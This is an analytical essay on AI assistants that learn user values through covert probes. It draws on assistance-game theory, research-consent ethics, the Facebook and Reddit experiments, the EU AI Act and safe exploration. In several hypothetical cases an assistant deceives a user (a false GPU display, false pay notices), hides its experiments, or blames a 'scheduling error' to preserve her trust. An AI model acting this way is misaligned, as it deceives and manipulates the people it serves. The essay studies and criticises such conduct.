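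If both machines in front of her are CPU machines, her choice reveals only whether she prefers Intel or AMD. But the assistant can alter the display so one looks like a GPU machine. If she picks that one, the assistant learns she prefers GPUs. She then gets a CPU machine she didn't knowingly choose, possibly with the processor she likes less.

In the paper, getting her favourite CPU type is worth 1 and getting the right machine later is worth 10. The comparison below assumes that every combination of preferences is equally likely and that both machines are actually CPU machines.

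| What the assistant and the engineer do | Her choice now | Its choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows the truth; she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| It shows a false GPU machine; she picks what looks best | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| It shows the truth; she picks by a prearranged code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| It shows the truth; she picks her favourite and also tells it whether she prefers GPUs | 1 | 10 | 11 |

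The false display loses her 0.5 on average and gains her 5, so an assistant that could choose only between the options in the first two rows would mislead her for her own benefit.

Under one possible code for the third row, she takes the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This code needs no false display, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on it and she would have to ignore which machine she likes. They say that a person "acts naively" if, whenever her choice can't affect the state of the world, she takes the option with the highest immediate reward.

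According to their Proposition 5.2, in some games every optimal policy pair includes a human who doesn't act naively, an assistant that interferes with her observations (both in single actions and in its policy as a whole), or both. In such a game, one of the optimal pairs combines a naive human with an interfering assistant. The result still holds if the assistant can send her any message it likes, because she has information the assistant lacks and needs a way to send it.

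The music study gives some reason to doubt that people act so naively. Its listeners changed how they used the buttons after reading a short description of the algorithm, without agreeing on a code. If the engineer knew what the assistant was trying to learn, she might find a way to signal it. But picking the first of two CPU machines doesn't express a preference as obviously as pressing "like" does.

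### What free communication changes

Free communication can remove the need for interference. If a partially observable assistance game has a free channel in each direction, with enough room for each side to send everything it privately knows, Theorem 5.3 guarantees an optimal policy pair in which the human is naive and assumes that the assistant is honest, and the assistant doesn't interfere in either sense. The last row of the table shows this case. Honesty is strictly better in the engineer example, but in other games an interfering pair could do equally well.

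The word "free" matters here. After a related theorem about messages from the assistant to the human, Emmons and colleagues caution that communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes fail to understand each other. This also applies to messages from the human to the assistant. With the payoffs above, the false display becomes the better option if telling the assistant about GPUs lowers the engineer's payoff by more than 0.5. Even if it doesn't lower her payoff at all, the assistant has to understand her correctly at least 95 per cent of the time for honesty to do as well as the false display.

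Emmons and colleagues defend the example by pointing out that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking before each one would be cumbersome. That doesn't favour the false display, because if one faked choice teaches the assistant enough to handle all the later decisions, so does one answer. The false display should therefore be compared with asking once, which usually takes little effort.

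The theorem also assumes that the human acts optimally. If she makes mistakes, an assistant can have another reason to interfere, even when neither side has private information to communicate. In another of the paper's examples, a person chooses between two settings for a command. She can learn which is better and by how much from a long manual page, or only which is better from a short summary. If she tends to make more errors when the options are close in value, she does slightly better on average with the summary (3.93 against 3.86). This gives the assistant a reason to withhold the manual that better communication wouldn't remove.

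The definition of interference is also limited because it compares only actions that bring the same immediate reward. Suppose the engineer minds being misled, and the reward function includes a penalty for it. The false display and the true one then bring different rewards, so comparing them no longer makes the false display count as observation interference. The assistant would weigh the penalty against the value of what it could learn. If it couldn't ask her, it would keep misleading her unless the penalty exceeded 4.5.

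### Whether interference is deception

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things she considers 70 per cent likely turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time. This holds even if the assistant changes its policy between rounds, as long as she knows its starting policy and how it makes changes. She doesn't need to be certain of the policy if she has accurate probabilities for what it might be. Interference then makes her less certain about the world, but not systematically wrong about it.

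Suppose that half of all pairs really include a GPU machine, and the assistant disguises a CPU machine as a GPU machine in each of the other pairs, so that every pair seems to include one. An engineer who knows this correctly gives each apparent GPU machine a 50 per cent chance of being real, while an engineer who believes the display is sure that every one is real and is wrong about half of them.

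Emmons and colleagues would say that the second engineer "observes naively", meaning she responds as if the assistant never interfered. Their argument about calibration doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't know the assistant's policy. The assistant deliberately gives her a false belief and relies on it to learn what she wants, which is deception in the ordinary sense. It does the same thing to both engineers, so whether its behaviour is deceptive depends on what each of them knows.

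The machine example works even if the engineer isn't fooled. If she knows the assistant's policy and prefers GPUs, she will still pick the apparent GPU machine, since it is the only one that might really have GPUs. The assistant learns just as much, and the false display amounts to an odd way of asking her a question. This suggests testing any concealed probe by asking whether it would still work if the person knew the assistant's policy.

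Ana's fifth option, in which the assistant makes her falsely believe that her pay has ended, fails this test. If she believes the notice, she goes to work if a shift is worth €30 to her in itself and stays at home if it is worth −€30 (leaving aside her rent), so the assistant learns which is true. But if she knows that the assistant sends four false notices for every true one, then when a notice arrives she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will still get her usual €60. Her expected pay is therefore €48, which is enough to get her to work in either case, so the assistant learns nothing.

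The probe works only while Ana is wrong about her pay, so the assistant can't defend it as mere interference. She is also likely to act on the false belief outside the experiment, for example by borrowing money or cancelling a trip. The engineer's false display, by contrast, affected only one choice between two machines.

Asking Ana doesn't need to work very well to be the better option. Suppose, generously, that the false notice would lead the assistant to the right job 85 per cent of the time, as the earlier probe did, and that her worry and disruption count for only 2 against it, on the scale where the right job is worth 10. The notice is then worth 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. A question that caused her almost no trouble would do as well if her answer led to the right job 65 per cent of the time.

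### Whether people notice covert steering

The closest evidence on whether people would notice a concealed probe and object comes from advertising. For *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred a profile of each user from the conversation, picked a product to match the topic and worked it into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, hidden advertisements or advertisements labelled "Sponsored". Each type had one version based on GPT-3.5 and one based on the stronger GPT-4o. Participants used the chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning a weekend away, and none of those shown advertisements knew beforehand that it contained any.

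An earlier version of the paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), reports that between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person took the repeated mentions of two learning sites to mean that the sites were popular and trustworthy. People who used GPT-4o with advertisements found it more helpful than those who used it without. Some who noticed the label felt angry and tricked.

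This evidence is about persuasion, not probes, the groups had only about 30 people each, and nobody used the chatbot for long. But the main finding probably carries over to probes, because a person can see a change without seeing the reason for it. Ana would notice that someone had cancelled her shifts and would probably blame the bakery.

The label did little to help. Only 51.7 per cent of the people shown it noticed it, and two clicked on it to find out more. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. An assistant's developers could similarly publish its policy on probes behind a link that hardly anyone opens. The calibration argument requires the person to know the policy, and a label that nearly half of users miss doesn't ensure that.

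## Consent to being experimented on

A scientist who wanted to cancel Ana's shifts to see how she reacted would normally need her permission, and at most universities a committee would have to approve the plan first. An AI assistant could do the same without asking anyone. If this counts as an experiment, and Ana hasn't already agreed to it by using the assistant, the assistant seems to need her permission as much as the scientist does.

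### What researchers owe the people they study

The rules on experimenting with people grew out of abuses. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, to avoid interrupting the project. The Belmont Report (1979), by a US national commission, set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good where possible) and justice (fairness in who bears the burdens). The duty to get consent comes mainly from respect for persons.

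The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should explain the purpose, procedure, risks and expected benefits, and tell people that they can ask questions and withdraw. They have to check that people have understood. They may not use threats or excessive rewards, and even an ordinary reward can be undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable. If Ana is behind on her rent, openly offering her money to take part in a test might be undue influence.

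Researchers may hide part of what they are doing only if the concealment is truly necessary for the study, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling people afterwards (debriefing) where appropriate. They must still answer direct questions truthfully. The commission also warned them to separate cases in which disclosure would ruin the research from cases in which it would only be inconvenient.

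US regulations known as the Common Rule put much of this into law for research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people with at least one from outside the institution, reviews most such studies. Under the consent provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), people must also learn how long the study will last and what alternatives they have, and they can stop at any time without penalty. A board can waive consent only if it finds that:

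- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use information that identifies people, they couldn't practicably do without it;
- the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare;
- people will get relevant information afterwards whenever that is appropriate.

The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines minimal risk relative to the harm and discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. It also exempts some brief, harmless experiments, such as having adults solve puzzles, from most of the rules if the subjects agree beforehand. When researchers deceive subjects about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if the subjects have agreed in advance to being unaware or misled. Debriefing can therefore add to these safeguards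 but can't replace them.

A researcher could hardly justify sending Ana a false notice that her pay had ended. The risk is more than minimal because she might borrow money or quit her job in response. The researcher could also ask her about her work instead. If she asked whether the notice was genuine, the researcher would have to tell her it was false.

### The argument for separate consent

The case for applying similar standards to value learners has three premises:

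1. Altering someone's circumstances in order to learn about them is an experiment on them.
2. Experiments on people need their consent.
3. Using a product does not give that consent.

If all three are true, a value learner needs consent to its probes that is separate from the user's agreement to use it.

When the assistant cancels a shift to see what happens, it manipulates Ana's environment. The Common Rule counts this as an intervention if it is done for research purposes, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If the assistant cancels the shift only to learn what Ana values, and uses the result only to help her, its probe probably falls outside that definition.

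The probe is then closer to what a doctor does. The Belmont commission counted diagnosis as practice rather than research, and held that trying something new on a patient does not by itself turn treatment into research. But doctors need consent too, so the comparison doesn't excuse the assistant from getting it. A patient who asks for help with a stomach complaint hasn't agreed to a biopsy, even if a biopsy is the best way to find out what is wrong.

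An assistant's developer would probably also use Ana's responses to improve the service for others. If the assistant probes her partly to learn about a thousand other bakery workers, the probing is much more like research. The commission's general rule was that an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

The second premise is too broad. A shopkeeper who moves the apples to the front of the shop to see if they sell better is experimenting on customers, but hardly anyone would say this requires their consent. The Common Rule also makes exceptions, such as letting federal agencies test changes to benefit levels without meeting its consent requirements, as long as they first publish the project on a public list. This exemption can cover changes that matter a great deal to the people who receive the benefits, so it is hard to defend by saying that the stakes are low.

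It is easier to defend the narrower premise that an experiment needs consent unless the risk is minimal and asking is impracticable. An autonomous car that edges towards another lane to test whether the driver there is paying attention can't ask for that driver's consent first. Ana's assistant talks to her every day and can ask, so it needs her consent even for a probe that carries little risk.

There is also a reason to ask for consent when the risk is low. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants provide a service, and infers that they should know about even small risks. Ana provides such a service whenever her response benefits other users.

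### Whether using a product counts as consent

The best-known test of the third premise is an experiment that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether the emotions in friends' posts affect what people write. The researchers weren't trying to learn anyone's values, but they changed what people saw and studied the response, as a value learner might.

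The experiment involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. The researchers reduced the number of positive posts in one group's News Feed, where users see what their friends have shared, and the number of negative posts in another's. Each time a user viewed the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID, though users could still find it on the friend's own page. Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list.

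People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and more negative words, by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points, and more positive words, by 0.06 points. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. This suggests that the average harm was tiny, but a small average doesn't rule out greater harm to some people. Word counts are also an indirect measure of how people feel.

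Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, disputes this in *In re: Facebook*. The policy in force during the experiment didn't mention research, testing or analysis, and Facebook added those words four months later, in May 2012. Facebook answered that the policy gave consent whether or not it used the word "research", according to *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014).

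That answer wouldn't be good enough even if the word had been there. Users didn't know the purpose or the procedure, had no sign that the experiment was happening, and could avoid it only by staying off Facebook. A better defence is that the formal rules didn't apply. Writing for the journal that published the study, Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, explained that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

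According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the main objections were that users had consented only to the standard terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the study's ethics. EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Irish and British data protection authorities said they would look into the matter. But the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists argued in *Nature* that the experiment was controversial but not an egregious breach of ethics or law. They thought it perverse to let companies study users for profit but penalise them for publishing the results. Kramer later conceded, in a statement quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, that the benefits may not have justified all the anxiety.

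In *Research at Facebook*, the company's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2014), wrote that it should have considered ways to do the research without an experiment. He announced an internal panel to review sensitive projects, such as those on emotions, but his list of changes did not include asking users for consent. A commentator at the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), which studies health law, asked whether the panel's lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether researchers could appeal its decisions.

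An assistant's developer could write a clearer clause than Facebook's, such as "we may change your schedule to learn what you value". This would be more honest, but it still wouldn't tell Ana how many shifts she might lose, or when. The Common Rule requires a consent form to begin with the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. Under ordinary terms of service, Ana also couldn't refuse the tests without giving up the assistant. The third premise therefore holds for those terms, though a separate agreement that she could refuse while keeping the assistant might work.

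### Covert comments on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich didn't even have a clause in the terms of service to rely on. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they tested how persuasive AI can be by using it to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted over 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In a complaint quoted by 9to5Mac, the moderators said the researchers also tried to compile the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the people they were replying to.

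The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments in a message to the moderators, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that their draft put the AI's comments at three to six times as persuasive as people's.

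The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. It also called the risks minimal and the insights important, and concluded that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then announced that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

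The researchers were probably right that they couldn't measure what they wanted to if they labeled each comment as AI-written. That justifies hiding which comments came from an AI, but not running the experiment without asking anyone. They could have recruited people who agreed to encounter some unlabeled AI comments over the next few months. Such volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, which would have weakened the results but not made them worthless. The researchers could also have approached the moderators, who had helped with earlier studies and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to do so when researchers contacted them first.

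The claim that the risks were minimal is also doubtful. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected it because the researchers had used deception to manipulate people without their consent. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, pointed out that members of the forum may no longer trust that they are talking to people. That harm extends to members who never read one of the comments, so asking only those who received a reply for consent would not have covered everyone affected.

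### Changes that nobody tests

Companies and governments routinely change people's circumstances without asking and without finding out whether the changes work. Facebook, for example, was already choosing which posts people saw and constantly adjusting how it chose them. If the bakery may move everyone to fixed salaries on a hunch, it seems odd to object when it first tries them on half the staff and compares the results. Requiring consent for experiments could discourage only those who want to learn whether their decisions do harm.

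Some evidence suggests that people object to experiments comparing two policies even when they find each policy acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. Some participants read that he prints safety instructions on doctors' badges, others that he hangs them up as posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to doctors with badges or rooms with posters to see which works better. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone. The effect also appeared among people with greater scientific literacy and among professionals in the relevant fields.

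Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, they asked people about changes a company might make and about experiments that tested those changes. When people found every change acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When they found one of the changes unacceptable, they objected to the experiment less than to that change.

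The same three researchers also pointed out that averaging ratings can make people appear to dislike experiments. Suppose half the participants give badges 5 points out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 4. If everyone gives the experiment the same score as the policy they like less, it averages 3, which is lower than both policies even though nobody rated it below the policy they like less. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment, and still found cases in which people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. So some people do seem to object to experiments as such, but it is less clear whether this is common or depends on the scenario.

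Neither result settles whether consent is needed, since people can be mistaken about whether to object. But the comparison with untested changes shows that the second premise must not rule out an experiment merely because someone learns from it. If the assistant has to pick between two grants that are equally good for Ana, choosing the one it will learn more from seems no worse than tossing a coin. Her general agreement to be helped is enough consent for that choice.

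The comparison fails for most of the probes that cause concern. Ana's contract lets the bakery change her shifts, but the assistant has only the authority she has given it. The hospital director also considers both badges and posters good for patients, whereas an assistant that quietly cancels Ana's shifts has no reason to do so except to learn from her loss. The prospect of learning something doesn't permit a cancellation that would otherwise be forbidden.

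### Agreeing to probes that nobody has described yet

Researchers who follow the Common Rule can describe a study before it begins because they designed it, but a value learner often can't describe its experiments in advance. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argue that autonomous experimentation, in which a system continually decides by itself what to try next on its users, raises ethical problems that the debate about Facebook's experiments had neglected. They also argue that some common safeguards don't work well against these problems.

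One problem is the number of probes. If the assistant made three small changes a day and Ana spent a minute considering each, she would spend about 18 hours a year on consent, and she would soon start to agree without reading the requests.

Another problem is that each probe depends on the response to the previous one. To find out what a shift is worth to Ana, within a range of −€100 to €100, the method described earlier changes her income seven times. The first change is always the same, but there are two possible second changes, four possible third changes, and so on, which makes 127 possible changes. Ana will experience seven of them, and nobody can tell her in advance which seven.

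But she can make a sensible decision without knowing. The assistant could tell her that it will vary her income up to seven times, by no more than €100 a shift, and finish within two months. These limits cover all 127 possibilities. This works because the designers fixed the method beforehand. It would not work for an assistant that could change anything in her life and hadn't yet decided what to change.

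The limits must also cover the probes taken together. If each of 1,000 probes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing Ana her job, each one may look acceptable, but the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A review of each probe by itself would miss this.

A value learner also can't tell how harmful a probe is without already knowing what the probe is meant to find out, a problem medical researchers usually don't have. Suppose the assistant cancels one of Ana's shifts and replaces the pay. If the shift is worth €30 to her apart from the money, she loses €30. If it is worth −€30, she gains €30. If the assistant considers these equally likely, it calculates an expected loss of zero, even though the probe may harm her.

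Asking for consent partly solves this problem, because Ana knows more than the assistant about what she would mind losing. If she refuses a paid evening off, the assistant learns something about her work from the refusal alone, without cancelling anything. But she may also be unsure what her shifts mean to her, and she might agree to give up something that turns out to matter a lot. The Common Rule addresses a similar problem by requiring researchers, where appropriate, to warn participants about risks that can't yet be foreseen and to tell them about significant findings during the study. The assistant could likewise return to Ana if her early responses suggest that the next probe would hurt her more than either of them expected. Her approval afterwards is a poor substitute for consent, because the probe may have helped to produce it.

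### People who never agreed

Ana's consent doesn't cover everyone a probe affects. When the assistant cancels her shift, the bakery is short of staff, a colleague may have to work late, and her family has less money if the assistant doesn't replace her pay.

The Belmont commission recognised that research can put subjects' families and society at risk. But under the Common Rule, people are human subjects only if the researcher obtains information about them. A review board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Ana's colleague is probably not a subject, though her manager might become one if the assistant also studied how the manager reacted. This leaves a gap for probes, because the colleague loses an evening whether or not the rule counts them as a subject.

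Asking everyone affected for consent is not realistic, and ordinary life doesn't require it. Ana can request a day off without her colleagues' consent, even if one of them may have to cover for her. A reasonable limit is that the assistant may impose on others only what Ana could fairly impose on them herself. It could request leave for her if she agreed, but it couldn't make her miss a shift without notice, because she would have no right to do that either. Ana would ordinarily be expected to talk to her family before doing something that seriously affected them, such as going a month without income, so the assistant should wait until she has.

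### Broad, tiered and revocable consent

With broad consent, a person agrees in advance to a general type of research. This would spare Ana thousands of requests. But the Code of Federal Regulations allows broad consent only for storing and reusing information and biological samples that identify people, and the description must be specific enough that a reasonable person would expect the kind of research that follows. The restriction makes sense because a new study of an old blood sample may threaten the donor's privacy, but it doesn't change the donor's circumstances, for example by canceling their shifts.

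Tiered consent suits probes better because Ana can give different answers for different kinds of probe. She might let the assistant vary the order in which it lists her options at any time, let it change her income by up to €50 a month, and require it to ask each time about anything that affects her job, housing or health. The tiers should be based on things she can check, such as euros, hours and who else is affected. If the assistant sorted probes by how much it expected her to mind, it would be relying on the beliefs about her values that it was trying to test. The money limits should apply to all the probes in a month combined, not to each probe separately.

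Revocable consent lets Ana stop at any time. This is the best protection against risks that neither she nor the assistant foresaw, as long as she knows a probe is under way. If the assistant secretly cancels her shifts and she blames the bakery, she has no reason to use her right to stop. Stopping also can't restore a job she has already lost. Withdrawing should also carry no penalty. An assistant that knows less about her may unavoidably give worse advice, but its developer shouldn't remove features that don't depend on the probes.

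Ana could also agree in advance to hidden probes within a tier, as subjects do under the exemption for deception. The assistant might tell her that one of its next fifty lists of recipes will contain a test, and tell her afterwards which one it was. This is fair for recipes. It wouldn't work for false notices about her pay, because those tests depend on her believing the notices, and the warning might also lead her to ignore a real one.

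A workable scheme would combine the tiers with a right to stop, and would keep any probe that seriously affects other people in the tier where the assistant must ask. It would rule out some informative probes, which is acceptable when the assistant can ask Ana about her work directly but would be harder to accept if people were often unable to answer.

### Which probes European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024, has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the system distorts behaviour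 without being intended to, so a developer can't avoid it by showing that a probe was meant only to learn what people value.

The false notice about Ana's pay could well meet this description if she quit her job because of it. The false display of a GPU machine would not, because getting the wrong processor for one job isn't a significant harm. The cancelled shifts are a harder case. The assistant hides the reason for them, but Ana knows they are gone and can decide what to do, so a court might not find that the assistant impaired her decision. An open offer of money would normally be lawful. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It could apply to an assistant that picked people who were short of money because they would react more strongly to changes in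 pay.

Articles 60 and 61 come closer to research ethics. They set conditions for testing certain high-risk AI systems in the real world before they go on sale, and the Act as adopted set them to apply from 2 August 2026. A developer needs a market surveillance authority to approve its testing plan, though under Article 60 the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 61, people must give informed consent beforehand, after being told about the aims, the duration, any inconvenience and their right to withdraw. They can leave without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted.

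These conditions would protect Ana if a company tried out a new shift-planning system at the bakery, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. They would probably not protect her from her own assistant. An assistant that works for her rather than her employer is unlikely to be on that list, and the articles cover the testing of AI systems before release, not released products that test their users. Unless such a product's probes are harmful enough to fall under Article 5, neither set of provisions requires it to ask for consent to each probe.

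## Probes whose effects cannot be undone

Ana has the right to stop a probe, but stopping it won't bring back shifts that the manager has already given to someone else. A learner that plans to restore everything after a probe has to work out before starting whether it will be able to.

### Getting back to the starting point

Robotics researchers face the same problem with machines that can break. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that any state can be reached from any other. Every mistake can then be repaired, so the algorithm can simply favour whatever it has tried least. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems aren't ergodic. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover by itself.

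They replace the assumption with a requirement. The explorer starts in a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At some random time *T* its operators recall it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

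Here β is the explorer's belief about how the world works, *P* is one version of the world drawn from that belief, $S_T$ is the state when the explorer is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the explorer gets home and 0 otherwise. The explorer must have a way back that works with probability at least δ.

The same return policy must work in every version of the world the explorer considers possible. Suppose Ana could get her shifts back by asking her manager or by going through her union, but only one of these would work, and trying the wrong one would permanently offend the manager. If the assistant can't tell which one would work, cancelling the shifts is unsafe even though a way back exists.

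Safety also has to be judged for a whole plan, because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one. Ana can miss one shift without consequences, but probably not twenty in a row. A list of permitted actions would therefore not be enough to protect her.

Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but it rejects some safe plans. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. With no safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and it reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 on the paper's scale. The reduction was 7,680 with δ = 0.98 and 35,975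 with δ = 0.70, while no plan could meet δ = 1.

The safety requirement improved the rover's learning because a stuck rover learns very little. Ana's assistant would also learn less if it wrecked her life, since she would stop using it. But unlike the rover, which can drive itself back, the assistant can undo its actions only if a manager agrees.

### Time, trust and memory

The formula protects only what the modeller includes in the state. If the state consists of Ana's shifts, pay and savings, restoring all three after two months counts as a complete return, even though Ana has lost two months of evenings with her colleagues and remembers those months.

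The modeller can't solve this by including everything in the state. If the state included the date, nobody could ever return to an earlier state. If it included Ana's memories, any probe she noticed would be irreversible. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and calling a probe reversible only means that its effects on the things that person chose can be undone.

Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their condition that requires a return within a fixed time. This would help if Ana's rent were due in three weeks, because getting her income back eventually would be too late. But getting it back in time wouldn't make up for what she goes through in the meantime.

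Trust is harder to include properly. If the designers add Ana's trust in the assistant to the state, losing it counts as a failure to return to the original state, but the assistant can keep her trust by hiding its probes from her. For example, asking the manager to restore her shifts could reveal that the assistant cancelled them, so it has a reason to blame a scheduling error. The state should instead record whether the assistant has deceived her. No concealed probe is then reversible, because telling her everything later doesn't undo the deception.

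### The learner needs the answer to judge the risk

Getting stuck in a crater is bad for any rover that still has ground to cover, but permanent changes to a person's life are not always bad. Paying off a debt is permanent, for example, and few people would want to undo it. A useful safety rule has to separate harmful permanent changes from harmless ones, which requires the learner to know what the person values.

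*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that begins with a set of moves it knows are safe and tries others only once it has learned enough to tell that they are safe too. This works if the rover can learn about danger a little at a time. The assistant could similarly begin by cancelling one shift, but Ana might welcome one free evening and still be miserable if she lost all her shifts.

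Suppose that the assistant wants to cancel Ana's shifts for a while, replace the pay and see whether she tries to get them back. As before, the answer would help it choose her next job and is worth 3.5 to her on average, on a scale where the right job is worth 10. But there is a 5 per cent chance that the manager never restores the shifts and she drops out of baking for good. That would be a loss of 100 if she values the work and 5 if she doesn't. With even odds between the two, the expected loss is

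$$0.05 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 5) \approx 2.6.$$

This is less than 3.5, so the assistant goes ahead. The result looks different when the two possibilities are considered separately. The table is based on the assumption that, without the probe, the assistant would toss a coin to choose between a bakery job and a warehouse job.

| | She values the work | She doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
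| Expected gain from the answer | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Expected permanent loss | 5 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Net effect | −1 | 2.75 | 0.9 |

If Ana values her work, the probe is a bad bet for her. The assistant takes the bet because it averages this case with the case in which she would hardly mind. Any learner that removes something to find out whether it matters has this problem, because the removal does the most harm if the thing does matter.

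The probe was a favourable bet given what the assistant knew at the time, but if Ana already knew that she loved baking, it was never favourable from her point of view.

The decision also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. At 7 per cent, the expected loss would be about 3.7, and the assistant would leave her shifts alone. Permanent losses are rare, so the assistant would need data on a large number of cancelled shifts to tell 5 per cent from 7.

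A stricter rule would allow a probe only if it benefits Ana under every hypothesis the assistant takes seriously. The assistant could then cancel her shifts only if the chance of permanent loss were below 4 per cent. But somebody has to decide which hypotheses are serious. If the assistant includes the remote possibility that any change to Ana's routine would devastate her, it can never change her routine.

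The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about learned preferences in general. When the estimate of a reward is very uncertain, the system should act conservatively or consult a person rather than just maximise the average. For example, a model that plans to reroute a computer network, but is unsure whether the operator would approve, should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. The textbook offers this advice as a direction for future work, not as a tested method.

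### Exploring enough to be optimal anywhere

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that in a dangerous world, a learner with a strong guarantee of eventually finding the best course of action cannot be safe, however carefully it explores.

They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best available:

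$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step *t*. The standard is lenient in one respect. It compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as anyone could in the trap.

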